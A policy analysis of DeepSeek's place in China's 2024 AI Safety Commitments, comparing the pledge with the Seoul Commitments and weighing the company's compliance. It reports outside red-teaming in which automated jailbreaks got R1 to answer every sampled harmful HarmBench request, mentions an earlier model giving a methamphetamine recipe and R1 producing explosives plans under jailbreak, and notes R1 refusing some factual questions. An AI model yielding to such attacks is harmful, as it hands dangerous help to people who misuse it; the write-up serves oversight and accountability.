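# DeepSeek and China's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

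## What DeepSeek signed in December 2024

The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are a voluntary pledge by Chinese technology companies to manage the risks of the artificial intelligence they build. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) issued the pledge. Seventeen companies signed it on 24 December 2024, including DeepSeek, which develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The pledge's six parts cover safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research.

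DeepSeek was still a young company in December 2024. Liang Wenfeng had founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had also co-founded. DeepSeek released its models with open weights, so anyone could download their parameters and run them beyond the developer's control. Few people outside the field had heard of the company. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, described it as a "previously little-known" start-up a week after its R1 model had drawn the world's attention in January 2025. Singer also recalled that people had easily jailbroken an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model, using prompts that got it to answer requests it should have refused. The model reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine.

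### The bodies behind the pledge

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, cites a 2021 count of more than 500 AIIA members, most of them big companies that do not specialise in AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), leads the alliance and serves as its secretariat. CAICT's experts contribute to policy and legislation, and their publications often reflect the ministry's view.

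The think tank CAICT researched, drafted and issued the commitments through AIIA, according to its 2026 research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The preamble nevertheless refers to "industry self-regulation". A company that signs such a text also sends a signal to a ministry. According to Singer, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and an earlier self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Chinese regulators later based their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on that work.

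Six of the signatories are large internet or hardware groups: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance (through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine). DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are start-ups that train large language models. Megvii, SenseTime, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI companies, 360 sells security software, and China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom come from the state telecoms sector. Moonshot, whose reasoning model Singer mentions alongside DeepSeek's, is not on the list. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories.

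DeepSeek signed through a Beijing company. The English text in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024) gives the company's name as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd.", a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name. The text has no clause on whether a signature binds the other companies in a group, such as DeepSeek's in Hangzhou. Commentators have not treated this as significant, and both Singer and the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI count DeepSeek as a signatory.

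### The six commitments

The pledge is harder to interpret because 安全 can mean safety or security, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out, and the English version switches between "safety", "security" and "safety and security". The term covers teams that defend servers, filter forbidden political content, or study whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. CAICT's own test suite, the AI Safety Benchmark, also covers a wide range of problems. Its 400,000 Chinese-language questions test for leaks of private data, bias and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers, while its category of "bottom lines and red lines" consists of politically sensitive and illegal content. A signatory can therefore do a lot of real 安全 work without addressing frontier risks, the severe harms that the most capable models might cause through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of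 human control.

The commitments also differ in how far an outsider can check them, since anyone can see whether a company has published what it promised, but usually not whether it has made the internal arrangements it promised.

**Safety teams and risk management.** Each company undertakes to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, to set up specialised teams, and to manage risk through the whole life of a model, from development to deployment. It also promises to "define realistic safety risk baselines" and to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The text contains no definition of a baseline. It could be a minimum of protection or a maximum of tolerable risk, and the company chooses where to put it. The Chinese wording is looser still, at least in the bilingual revision of July 2025, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety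 Commitments Framework* (2025), where the English "realistic" stands for a phrase closer to "in line with actual needs". (CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese institutions that includes CAICT.)

Only the company knows whether it has a safety team, how many people work in it and whether they can delay a launch, unless it discloses this. Outsiders can check more of the open-source promise, which is probably the most important line in the document for DeepSeek. Once the weights are public, anyone can examine whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests, what the licence forbids and what warnings the documentation contains. The download does not include guardrails, the filters that a developer runs around its own hosted model. Outsiders also have no standard for judging whether the protections are "appropriate".

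Signatories agree to "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", and to use specialists in simulation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully). For large models, they agree to prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, the sectors where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. The testing commitment does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

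Outside researchers can attack a model after its release, and if its weights are open, they don't need the developer's permission. Their results are good evidence about the model but weaker evidence of whether the developer kept its promise to red-team it. A model that gives way to simple attacks may come from a company that never ran a red team, ran one only on Chinese political content, or read the findings and released the model anyway. The timing, scope and findings of the tests are internal to the company, and the commitment doesn't require their publication. It also doesn't specify what a company should do after a bad result.

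**Data security.** The third commitment covers training data and the data that users provide. Companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, in which somebody plants corrupted material in the training set, and to encrypt operational data and restrict access to it. They also promise to keep models from giving out information without authorisation. Outsiders can hardly ever confirm that a company has kept this commitment, because almost all of these measures are invisible from outside while they work. They can sometimes show that a company has broken it, if a researcher gets a model to reveal private information or finds an unprotected database.

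**Infrastructure security.** DeepSeek promised to monitor the hardware and software on which its AI systems run, carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and prepare an emergency response with clear responsibilities. The public learns about such arrangements mainly when they fail, from the breach itself and how fast the company reacts.

Open weights complicate this commitment because many of the machines that run DeepSeek's models belong to other people. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a popular tool for running models privately. When people used it to run DeepSeek, it left a network port open by default and required no authentication, so strangers could reach the service and extract sensitive data. The commitment refers to "software and hardware used in AI system deployments", but it is unclear whether a developer has any duty to people who deploy its model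 on their own.

**Transparency.** This commitment is the easiest to check, because keeping it means publishing information. Companies promise to disclose their safety and security governance measures "proactively", to explain clearly what a model can do, what it is suitable for and what its limits are, and to tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". An outsider can check whether a company has published a model card, which describes a model's properties, uses, limits and test results, and whether the card mentions risks. A general warning in the terms of service would arguably be enough to meet the promise on risks. The promise on governance measures is harder to meet because the company has to describe what it does internally, though only the company can tell whether that description is complete.

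**Safety research.** Signatories promise to study risks in new applications, including agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and "embodied intelligence", which mostly means robots. The listed risks are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last phrase is the closest the 2024 text comes to mentioning loss of human control, and it appears as a research subject, with no safeguard attached. Companies also promise to share their findings with the public, which outsiders can check by counting and reading the papers. Unpublished research would not fulfil this promise. The commitment sets no minimum, so a single paper on bias could be enough.

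### What the text leaves out

The pledge does not set a level of risk that a model must not exceed. The "baselines" in the first commitment could have served that purpose, but companies do not have to publish them or act on them. The pledge therefore creates no duty to halt development or hold back a release. A company that found a serious danger would need a process for "risk identification and mitigation", but it could then decide that the mitigation was good enough.

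The pledge also doesn't appoint an auditor. Its preamble makes the companies "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but gives no one in particular the right to inspect anything. CAICT would be the obvious candidate. It has evaluated AI systems for outside companies since 2018, and by March 2024 it had tested more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. The pledge gives it no such role, and CAICT's January 2026 report still described testing as a future way to confirm companies' disclosures. The pledge also sets no deadlines for keeping its promises and no penalty for breaking them, not even removal from the list.

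CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to send in details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation, so that it could compile good practice for the industry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the two American developers tie safeguards to their models' dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI read the request as a sign of "serious implementation intentions" and called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Both judgements seem fair, but Concordia AI had itself worked with CAICT in 2024 to collect examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, and a company could ignore the request without breaking the pledge.

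Chinese companies have binding duties under rules separate from the pledge. The Interim Measures on generative AI services of July 2023 require developers to register chatbots and image generators with the government if they offer them to the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024 counted 302 registered systems by the end of that year. The review likens registration to licensing, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company can therefore meet all its legal duties without acting on any of the pledge's promises, or the reverse.

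### The comparison with Seoul

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the Chinese pledge closely mirrors the Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Singer suspects that they directly inspired it. The two texts clearly overlap on red-teaming, reporting what models can and cannot do, and research. They overlap much less on what a company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous, which is the main subject of the Seoul text.

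The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the process in eight paragraphs. A company assesses the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless safeguards reduce it, explains how it chose them and gives concrete examples. It states which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, and what it will do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It had to publish all this as a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

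Suppose a developer discovers shortly before a launch that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. A company that had kept the Seoul Commitments would already have a published threshold for severe risks, and would have to bring the risk below it or withhold the model. A company bound only by the AI Safety Commitments should have tested the model, have some process for dealing with the results, and warn the public of the risk in its documentation. It could then release the weights immediately. Only the promise of "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases might prevent this, and the company itself decides what is appropriate.

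The Chinese text goes further in other places. Its promises on data poisoning, encryption, access control and penetration testing are more detailed than those in the Seoul Commitments, whose security provisions mostly concern protecting unreleased model weights. It applies to AI models in general, while the Seoul Commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Seoul text also has no provision written for open releases, which is an odd gap because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

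The Seoul Commitments are also voluntary. Companies write their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may withhold commercially sensitive details. No auditor checks the result, and there is no penalty for a breach. Their advantage over the AI Safety Commitments is that they call for a specific document by a specific date, so anyone could see in February 2025 which companies had produced one.

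The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul Commitments, of which Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company. Singer reports that people behind the commitments had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but does not name them. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025). This brought the number of Chinese signatories to three, the same number Concordia AI gives in its newsletter on the first quarter of 2025. All three had also signed the AIIA pledge. DeepSeek did not join the Seoul Commitments with them. In September 2025, CAICT put the Seoul total at 20 companies, which matches the first sixteen plus the four from February, so DeepSeek had evidently still not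 joined.

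## R1 and the first judgements of compliance, January to June 2025

DeepSeek released two important models within about four weeks of signing the pledge. V3, a general-purpose model, came out in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, followed in January 2025. Each model came with open weights and a detailed technical paper, which was the obvious place to disclose the limits and risks that DeepSeek had promised to make public.

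### What DeepSeek disclosed about V3 and R1

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one training method that might be relevant to safety. When a program couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek used "constitutional AI", in which a model judges answers against written principles and its judgements guide further training. DeepSeek reported "notable alignment effects", but its evidence was better performance in subjective evaluations. It did not publish the principles, so readers can't tell whether any concerned harm.

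The paper also reports "Safety" scores from RewardBench, which tests how well a model picks the better of two answers. V3 scored 87.0, close to the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o and a little below the 91.1 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test does not measure whether a model's own answers are safe, and a model can recognise a safe answer without giving one. None of the benchmarks for V3's own answers covers harmful output. The limitations DeepSeek listed were the amount of hardware the model needs and its speed.

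DeepSeek disclosed slightly more about R1. According to the original January version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training had four stages, and the last one aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Helpfulness scores depended only on the final answer, while harmlessness scores covered the whole output, including the reasoning. This is sensible because dangerous details can appear in the reasoning even when the model ends by refusing. But the paper does not list the harms DeepSeek had in mind or measure how much the training reduced them.

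The only effect of this training that DeepSeek quantified was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1 scored 63.7, against 68.0 for V3. DeepSeek said that R1 tended to refuse some questions after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning for safety), and that it could have scored over 70 without it. On the English SimpleQA, R1 scored 30.1 and V3 scored 24.9. Because the refusals lowered scores mainly on Chinese factual questions, they probably concerned politically sensitive topics, although DeepSeek gave no examples.

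The paper contains no safety benchmark, no red-teaming results and no assessment of whether R1 could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Its section on limitations covers weak function calling, language mixing, sensitivity to prompt wording and slow progress in software engineering. DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding, where the two were about equal. Singer noted in January 2025 that OpenAI had rated o1's risks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium", while DeepSeek's paper has no such rating for R1.

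Commentators have largely overlooked a further problem with the open release. DeepSeek published the weights of eight models with the paper, but only R1 itself went through the harmlessness stage. R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, received rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek made the other six, which were smaller, by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It gave them no reinforcement learning and left that to "the broader research community". Some may have kept safety training from their original developers. Still, for seven of the eight models, the paper mentions none of the safety measures that the pledge promises for open-source releases.

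### The first outside tests

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known test on 31 January 2025. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and illegal activities, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, and used both software and human checks to decide whether an attack had worked. R1 blocked none of the prompts. The test cost less than $50. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

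The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1-preview, an early version of o1. For the other four models, which came from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range of 36% to 96%. The model at 96% blocked two of the 50 prompts. R1 therefore did much worse than o1-preview, but 50 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish it from the weakest of the other models.

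Cisco counted an attack as successful if the model answered a harmful request affirmatively, which does not show that the answer would have been much use to a criminal. Its researchers suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The experiment could not establish this because it did not include a version of R1 trained another way, and because o1-preview, the other reasoning model tested, resisted the attacks best. Cisco also had a commercial interest because it sells a product that uses a similar testing method, and it advised businesses to buy third-party guardrails.

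Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, reached similar conclusions that month. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) rated R1 as 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output and four times more likely to produce insecure code. It also found R1 highly vulnerable to producing content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ratios are large partly because o1 is a demanding standard, at least judging by the Cisco test.

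The Chinese-language results are more mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested R1 and V3 for China Unicom, a state telecoms company that was not among the first signatories of the pledge. They used CHiSafetyBench, which follows a Chinese government standard for generative AI services. One part has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and the other has risky questions that a model should refuse. The test does not include an automated search for jailbreaks. The table compares the two DeepSeek models with the best score among a group of older Chinese models.

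| Measure | R1 | V3 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises risky content, overall | 71.4% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Recognises discrimination | 50.2% | 67.0% | 86.5% |
| Recognises violations of values | 64.9% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Refuses risky questions, overall | 67.6% | 59.8% | 77.7% |
| Refuses questions on discrimination | 32.0% | 23.9% | 59.7% |
| Refuses questions on violations of values | 94.0% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
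| Gives harmful answers | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

"Values" here largely means political content, such as threats to national unity. R1 refused such questions more often than any other model in the comparison, yet it was poor at recognising the same kind of content in multiple-choice form. In one example from the paper, R1 was asked whether a person who had posted "evidence" that a disputed reef belonged to the Philippines was inciting secession. It recited the Chinese government's position on the South China Sea instead of choosing an option. If the researchers marked such replies as wrong, R1 may have scored poorly partly because it was too cautious.

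Zhang and colleagues asked R1 their questions directly and found a harm rate of 0%, while Cisco attacked the model and reported 100%, so the two results are compatible. The harm rate also seems to be a narrow measure, since Zhang and colleagues presented as a failure another example, in which R1 explained how a company could use its culture to discriminate by age. Together, the two studies describe a model with some safety training, which was strongest on Chinese political content and failed easily under attack.

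### The exposed database

On 29 January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found a more basic failure in DeepSeek's own systems (Fortune, 2025). A DeepSeek database had been open to anyone on the internet without a password, and Wiz's researchers had found it within minutes of looking. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz examined it only enough to establish what was there and informed DeepSeek, which promptly closed the access.

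The unprotected logs are the clearest conflict with the pledge in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek had promised to encrypt operational data and restrict access to authorised users. The logs went back to 6 January, less than two weeks after it signed, and were neither encrypted nor restricted. Judging a jailbreak against the pledge requires knowing what the developer did before the release, whereas here the pledge covered the missing protections directly.

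The promises on infrastructure are harder to judge. DeepSeek had promised regular penetration tests, and a competent test would probably have found a database that strangers found in minutes, but the last test may have taken place before somebody opened the database by mistake. The quick repair counts in DeepSeek's favour, since the pledge also covers emergency response. But the pledge includes "post-incident improvement solutions" too, and fixing one database does not show that DeepSeek changed the practices behind the error. Wiz's account does not establish whether anyone else had copied the data.

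### How observers read the pledge

Singer's Carnegie article appeared on 28 January, one day before Wiz's announcement and three days before Cisco's. It discusses developers' promises and was written before there was much evidence of their conduct. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards, and cited the pledge's similarity to the Seoul Commitments as evidence.

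Singer saw this as part of a pattern in which the Chinese government launches a domestic project in its own political language before it joins an international one. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit. Singer therefore thought more Chinese companies might join the Seoul Commitments in Paris. Two did, but DeepSeek was not one of them.

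The similarity between the texts is weaker evidence of a consensus among developers than it appears. CAICT drafted the pledge, so the resemblance is mostly evidence about CAICT. The companies accepted the text, which is some evidence that they agreed with it, but they would have had reasons to sign almost any reasonable pledge that a ministry's think tank proposed.

Singer also argued that MIIT's backing gave the pledge weight regardless of what the companies believed, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities and earlier AIIA work had foreshadowed binding rules. Some support for this came on 27 March 2025, when a technical committee under MIIT released a draft plan for standards on data security, infrastructure security and risk governance, according to Concordia AI, with completion due in two to three years. These subjects overlap with the pledge, although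 the plan covers many others and it is unclear whether the pledge influenced it. However, the Cyberspace Administration of China, not MIIT, approves chatbots for the Chinese public, so a company does not lose its permission to operate simply by disappointing MIIT.

Concordia AI also viewed the pledge favourably, but cautioned that both it and the Seoul Commitments were "inherently limited by their voluntary nature". Signatories had to report to CAICT by 15 March 2025, about eight weeks after R1's release, so an honest report from DeepSeek would have had to describe the safety team and evaluation data behind a model that outsiders had just jailbroken. It is unclear whether DeepSeek replied. CAICT published examples of companies' practices only later, and a private reply would not in itself have fulfilled the promise of public disclosure.

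DeepSeek had promised transparency and then released R1 with almost no safety documentation, but criticism of this inconsistency is hard to find in commentary from the first half of 2025. Critics of R1's safety generally did not mention the pledge, and those who wrote about the pledge did not examine R1's paper.

The first group includes Cisco, Wiz and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek sacrificed protections to serve the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence, and calls for a ban under the law Congress had passed to deal with TikTok. It offers no direct evidence that the party influenced decisions about R1's safety.

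Some of its figures also need correcting. CSIS says GPT-4o blocked 86% of Cisco's harmful prompts. That would mean only 14% of the attacks succeeded, well below the lowest figure in SecurityWeek's range, so CSIS seems to have mistaken the share of attacks that succeeded for the share that were blocked. Its claim that criminals are 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than other models probably comes from Enkrypt AI's figure, which compared DeepSeek's harmful output only with o1's.

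The most direct challenge to Singer came on 30 July 2025 and targeted the pledge itself. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) argued that Chinese authorities and companies understand "AI safety and security" as putting political security first. Colville cited standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 with input from ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories. They require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, that cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Colville also asked an updated version of R1 to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. It named none and gave a stock answer about the government's support for ethnic cultures.

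Colville shows convincingly what Chinese developers routinely have to test for. The argument is weaker as an interpretation of the pledge, which came from a different part of the state and does not mention political content. The two readings are also partly compatible, since CAICT may have wanted to bring companies closer to foreign practice on severe risks, while the companies' existing safety teams spent most of their time on political content. But if Colville is right about how signatories understood red-teaming, DeepSeek could have kept its promise with tests unrelated to the requests in HarmBench.

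### Did DeepSeek break its promises?

The jailbreak results do not prove that DeepSeek failed to test R1, because Cisco's figures show that the attacks also worked on models from companies with established red teams. But some evidence suggests that DeepSeek's testing was narrow. SecurityWeek reported that several security firms had broken R1 with well-known methods that other developers had already addressed. A red team looking for such weaknesses should have found them. Zhang and colleagues recorded far more refusals on political values than on discrimination, which is what one would expect if DeepSeek had concentrated on politically sensitive content. DeepSeek would find "rigorously" the hardest word in the pledge to defend, but nobody outside the company knew what tests it had run.

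The case against DeepSeek on transparency is stronger because it depends on what the company published. DeepSeek described R1's capabilities in detail and was frank about several technical weaknesses, so it kept part of the promise. A service agreement can carry warnings, so their absence from the paper is not in itself a breach. But DeepSeek had also promised to disclose its safety governance measures "proactively", and neither paper identifies a person responsible for safety, a safety team or a process for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

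DeepSeek could reply that the pledge set no deadline and that four weeks was too short to prepare such disclosures. It could also point to OpenAI, which released its research agent Deep Research in February 2025 without the safety report it had promised for major releases. The first defence was reasonable in January but much less so by June. DeepSeek added substantial safety material to the R1 paper only in the version *Nature* published in September.

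## Disclosures and disputes, July 2025 to January 2026

On 26 July 2025, CAICT released a revised pledge, renamed the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's flagship AI event. It presented the text jointly with institutions including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, at a session that CnAISDA organised.

### The revised text

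The first five commitments did not change, so the promises on testing, open releases and transparency stayed as loose as before. The sixth, on safety research, now also says that companies will assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This brings the pledge a little closer to the Seoul Commitments, though it still sets no thresholds and doesn't require companies to hold back a dangerous model. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference points out that the text doesn't define the frontier risks either. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, was more specific at the same session, warning that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains.

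The revised commitment also omits the earlier references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which were the pledge's only hint at loss of control. It covers people who abuse AI systems, but not systems that their operators cannot control.

If DeepSeek took the promise to prevent abuse literally, it would have to find and reduce dangerous abilities before each release, because it cannot watch for abuse by people who run the downloaded weights.

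A new seventh commitment is for companies to take part in international discussions of AI safety and share what they learn about identifying and reducing risks. It also covers public education and skills training. A company could probably meet most of this commitment by sending staff to conferences.

### CAICT's website and its follow-up

CAICT and AIIA launched a website for the pledge at the same time. According to Concordia AI, the site listed five new signatories alongside the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of large language models.

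The website also summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the original six commitments. CAICT had been collecting these practices since March, and the summaries were the first information from signatories' submissions to be made public. Concordia AI, which had seen CAICT's original request for information as a sign of serious intent, judged the summaries "relatively generic" and found little detail in them about any individual company. The list may help a company set up a safety team, but outsiders can't use it to check whether DeepSeek has one.

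CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification. In its January 2026 report, it still described testing as future work. CAICT has long experience evaluating AI systems, so a lack of technical means is unlikely to explain the delay.

### Was DeepSeek absent from the revision?

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". Singer had earlier cited the pledge as evidence of a consensus between American and Chinese developers, so the remark suggested that the most famous signatory had backed away. A reader, citing CAICT's website, called the article highly misleading. The reader argued that the "second round" was only AIIA's plan for future work, which nobody had yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had already disclosed in July how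 it was carrying out the original pledge.

DeepSeek appears to have remained a signatory of the original pledge. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original group, and CAICT's January 2026 total of 22 matches the original 17 plus those five. The framework names no companies, and its preamble presents CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions and think tanks, as launching it. DeepSeek's absence from the text is therefore very weak evidence that it had left the pledge.

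The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which Stanford University's research centre CRFM compiled to score the company's openness, also cites CAICT's website and includes a first-person statement: "We also participated in the China AI Safety and Security Commitments Framework." The wording suggests that someone at DeepSeek wrote the statement, but the author is not identified. "Participated" could mean signing the 2024 pledge, contributing to the 43 practices or endorsing the new text.

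The reader's account has weaknesses too. The framework consists of seven commitments in the same form as the original six, so "work plan" is an odd description of it, although the term fits CAICT's announcement about disclosure and testing. DeepSeek may well have sent CAICT an account of its practices, but the summaries are too generic to confirm what it reported. Elmgren, Singer and Guest may be right in the narrow sense that DeepSeek did not endorse the two new promises, though no public evidence settles this. There is no good evidence that the company withdrew from the pledge.

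The same article makes the harsher claim that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. This does not apply to DeepSeek, which never signed those commitments.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek addressed the promise of transparency most directly in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. The document is undated, but Stanford's researchers quoted it in scores they had finished by October 2025. In it, DeepSeek explains in plain language how its models work, where the training data comes from and how it filters out hate speech, pornography and violence. DeepSeek also says that it uses "specialized safety data" in the later stages of training, and that it encrypts and anonymises any user input it trains on. Users can opt out of having their input used this way.

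The document lists one limitation, hallucination, in which a model makes things up. It lists the misuse risks as privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek states that it has internal risk management systems, assesses the safety of its models and conducts red-teaming.

These statements follow the pledge quite closely and improve on the V3 and R1 papers of the previous winter, which mentioned no such systems. But they are only a couple of sentences long, and DeepSeek does not say who is responsible for safety, what the red team tests or what happens when it finds a problem. With this document, DeepSeek arguably keeps its promise to tell the public about limits and risks, but it makes only a token start on its promise to disclose governance measures.

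In the supplement to the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that the model's reasoning ability could make such plans more practical, and that other people could remove its protections through further training. DeepSeek tested R1 on six publicly available safety benchmarks and on its own questions, in 50 languages and under jailbreak attacks. It compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

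DeepSeek also described the guardrails on its hosted service. Software checks each conversation against a list of risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3, which decides whether to block the answer. The guardrails made the most difference on HarmBench, which Cisco had also used. R1 responded safely to 89.3% of requests with the guardrails and 35.0% without them. GPT-4o scored 72.7% and o1 84.0%. On the other five benchmarks, R1 scored between about 95% and 98%, close to its competitors.

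Some of the harmful content was in R1's reasoning, so the score without guardrails rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek judged only the final answers. The company attributed much of the weakness to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less alarming than requests for explosives. Still, DeepSeek concluded that R1 by itself was about as safe as GPT-4o overall, which seems generous because GPT-4o did much better on the hardest of the six tests.

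DeepSeek found that open models were more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones, and it advised anyone building a service on them to add guardrails. The pledge requires this kind of warning for open releases. But the warning came eight months after people had started downloading R1, and those who downloaded it had to build the guardrails themselves. The MIT licence on the weights sets no limits on use, as Stanford CRFM noted, so the prohibitions in DeepSeek's terms of service apply only to its own products.

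The pledge does not require DeepSeek to publish test results, and the company may have done further tests without publishing them. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks. If the report is correct, DeepSeek took these risks more seriously than its public documents suggest. But a single anonymous source is not enough to establish how thorough the tests were or whether DeepSeek changed anything because of them.

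One explanation for this reticence is that Chinese companies answer mainly to their regulators. According to the first-person statement in Stanford CRFM's report, China relies on formal legislation and oversight, not only on voluntary commitments, so such commitments are a poor basis for comparing companies across countries. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives this argument some support. It credits Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting with making companies there more accountable in some areas than Western ones.

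The explanation accounts less well for DeepSeek's silence about a pledge it chose to sign. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which operates under the same laws, answered it and let outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship.

### How outsiders scored the disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The researchers invited companies to submit their own reports, but for DeepSeek and five others they gathered the information themselves, using AI agents to search and checking each item by hand. DeepSeek received 32 points for R1. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, with an average of about 41. DeepSeek was in a middle group that averaged 36 and also included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

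DeepSeek earned most of its points for technical openness. It disclosed the model's architecture, training stages, hardware and weights. Five groups of indicators, 25 in all, deal with safety and accountability, and DeepSeek scored on only three of them.

| Group of indicators | Points | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1 of 5 | A list of risks considered |
| Safety measures in training and against theft | 1 of 5 | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
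| Monitoring after release | 0 of 7 | |
| Protections in products and for other developers | 0 of 5 | |
| Accountability | 1 of 3 | Participation in the CnAISDA framework |

DeepSeek got no point for publishing risk evaluations, because the indicator requires a company to publish them when it releases the model. It also got no points for risk thresholds, outside testing before release, a body that reviews models before deployment, or a policy to protect whistleblowers. It had an email address for reporting vulnerabilities but no published policy on how it handles reports. Although DeepSeek accepted "the oversight of all stakeholders" in the pledge, its terms of service forbid people to probe its systems for weaknesses without permission. Researchers can still test the downloaded weights.

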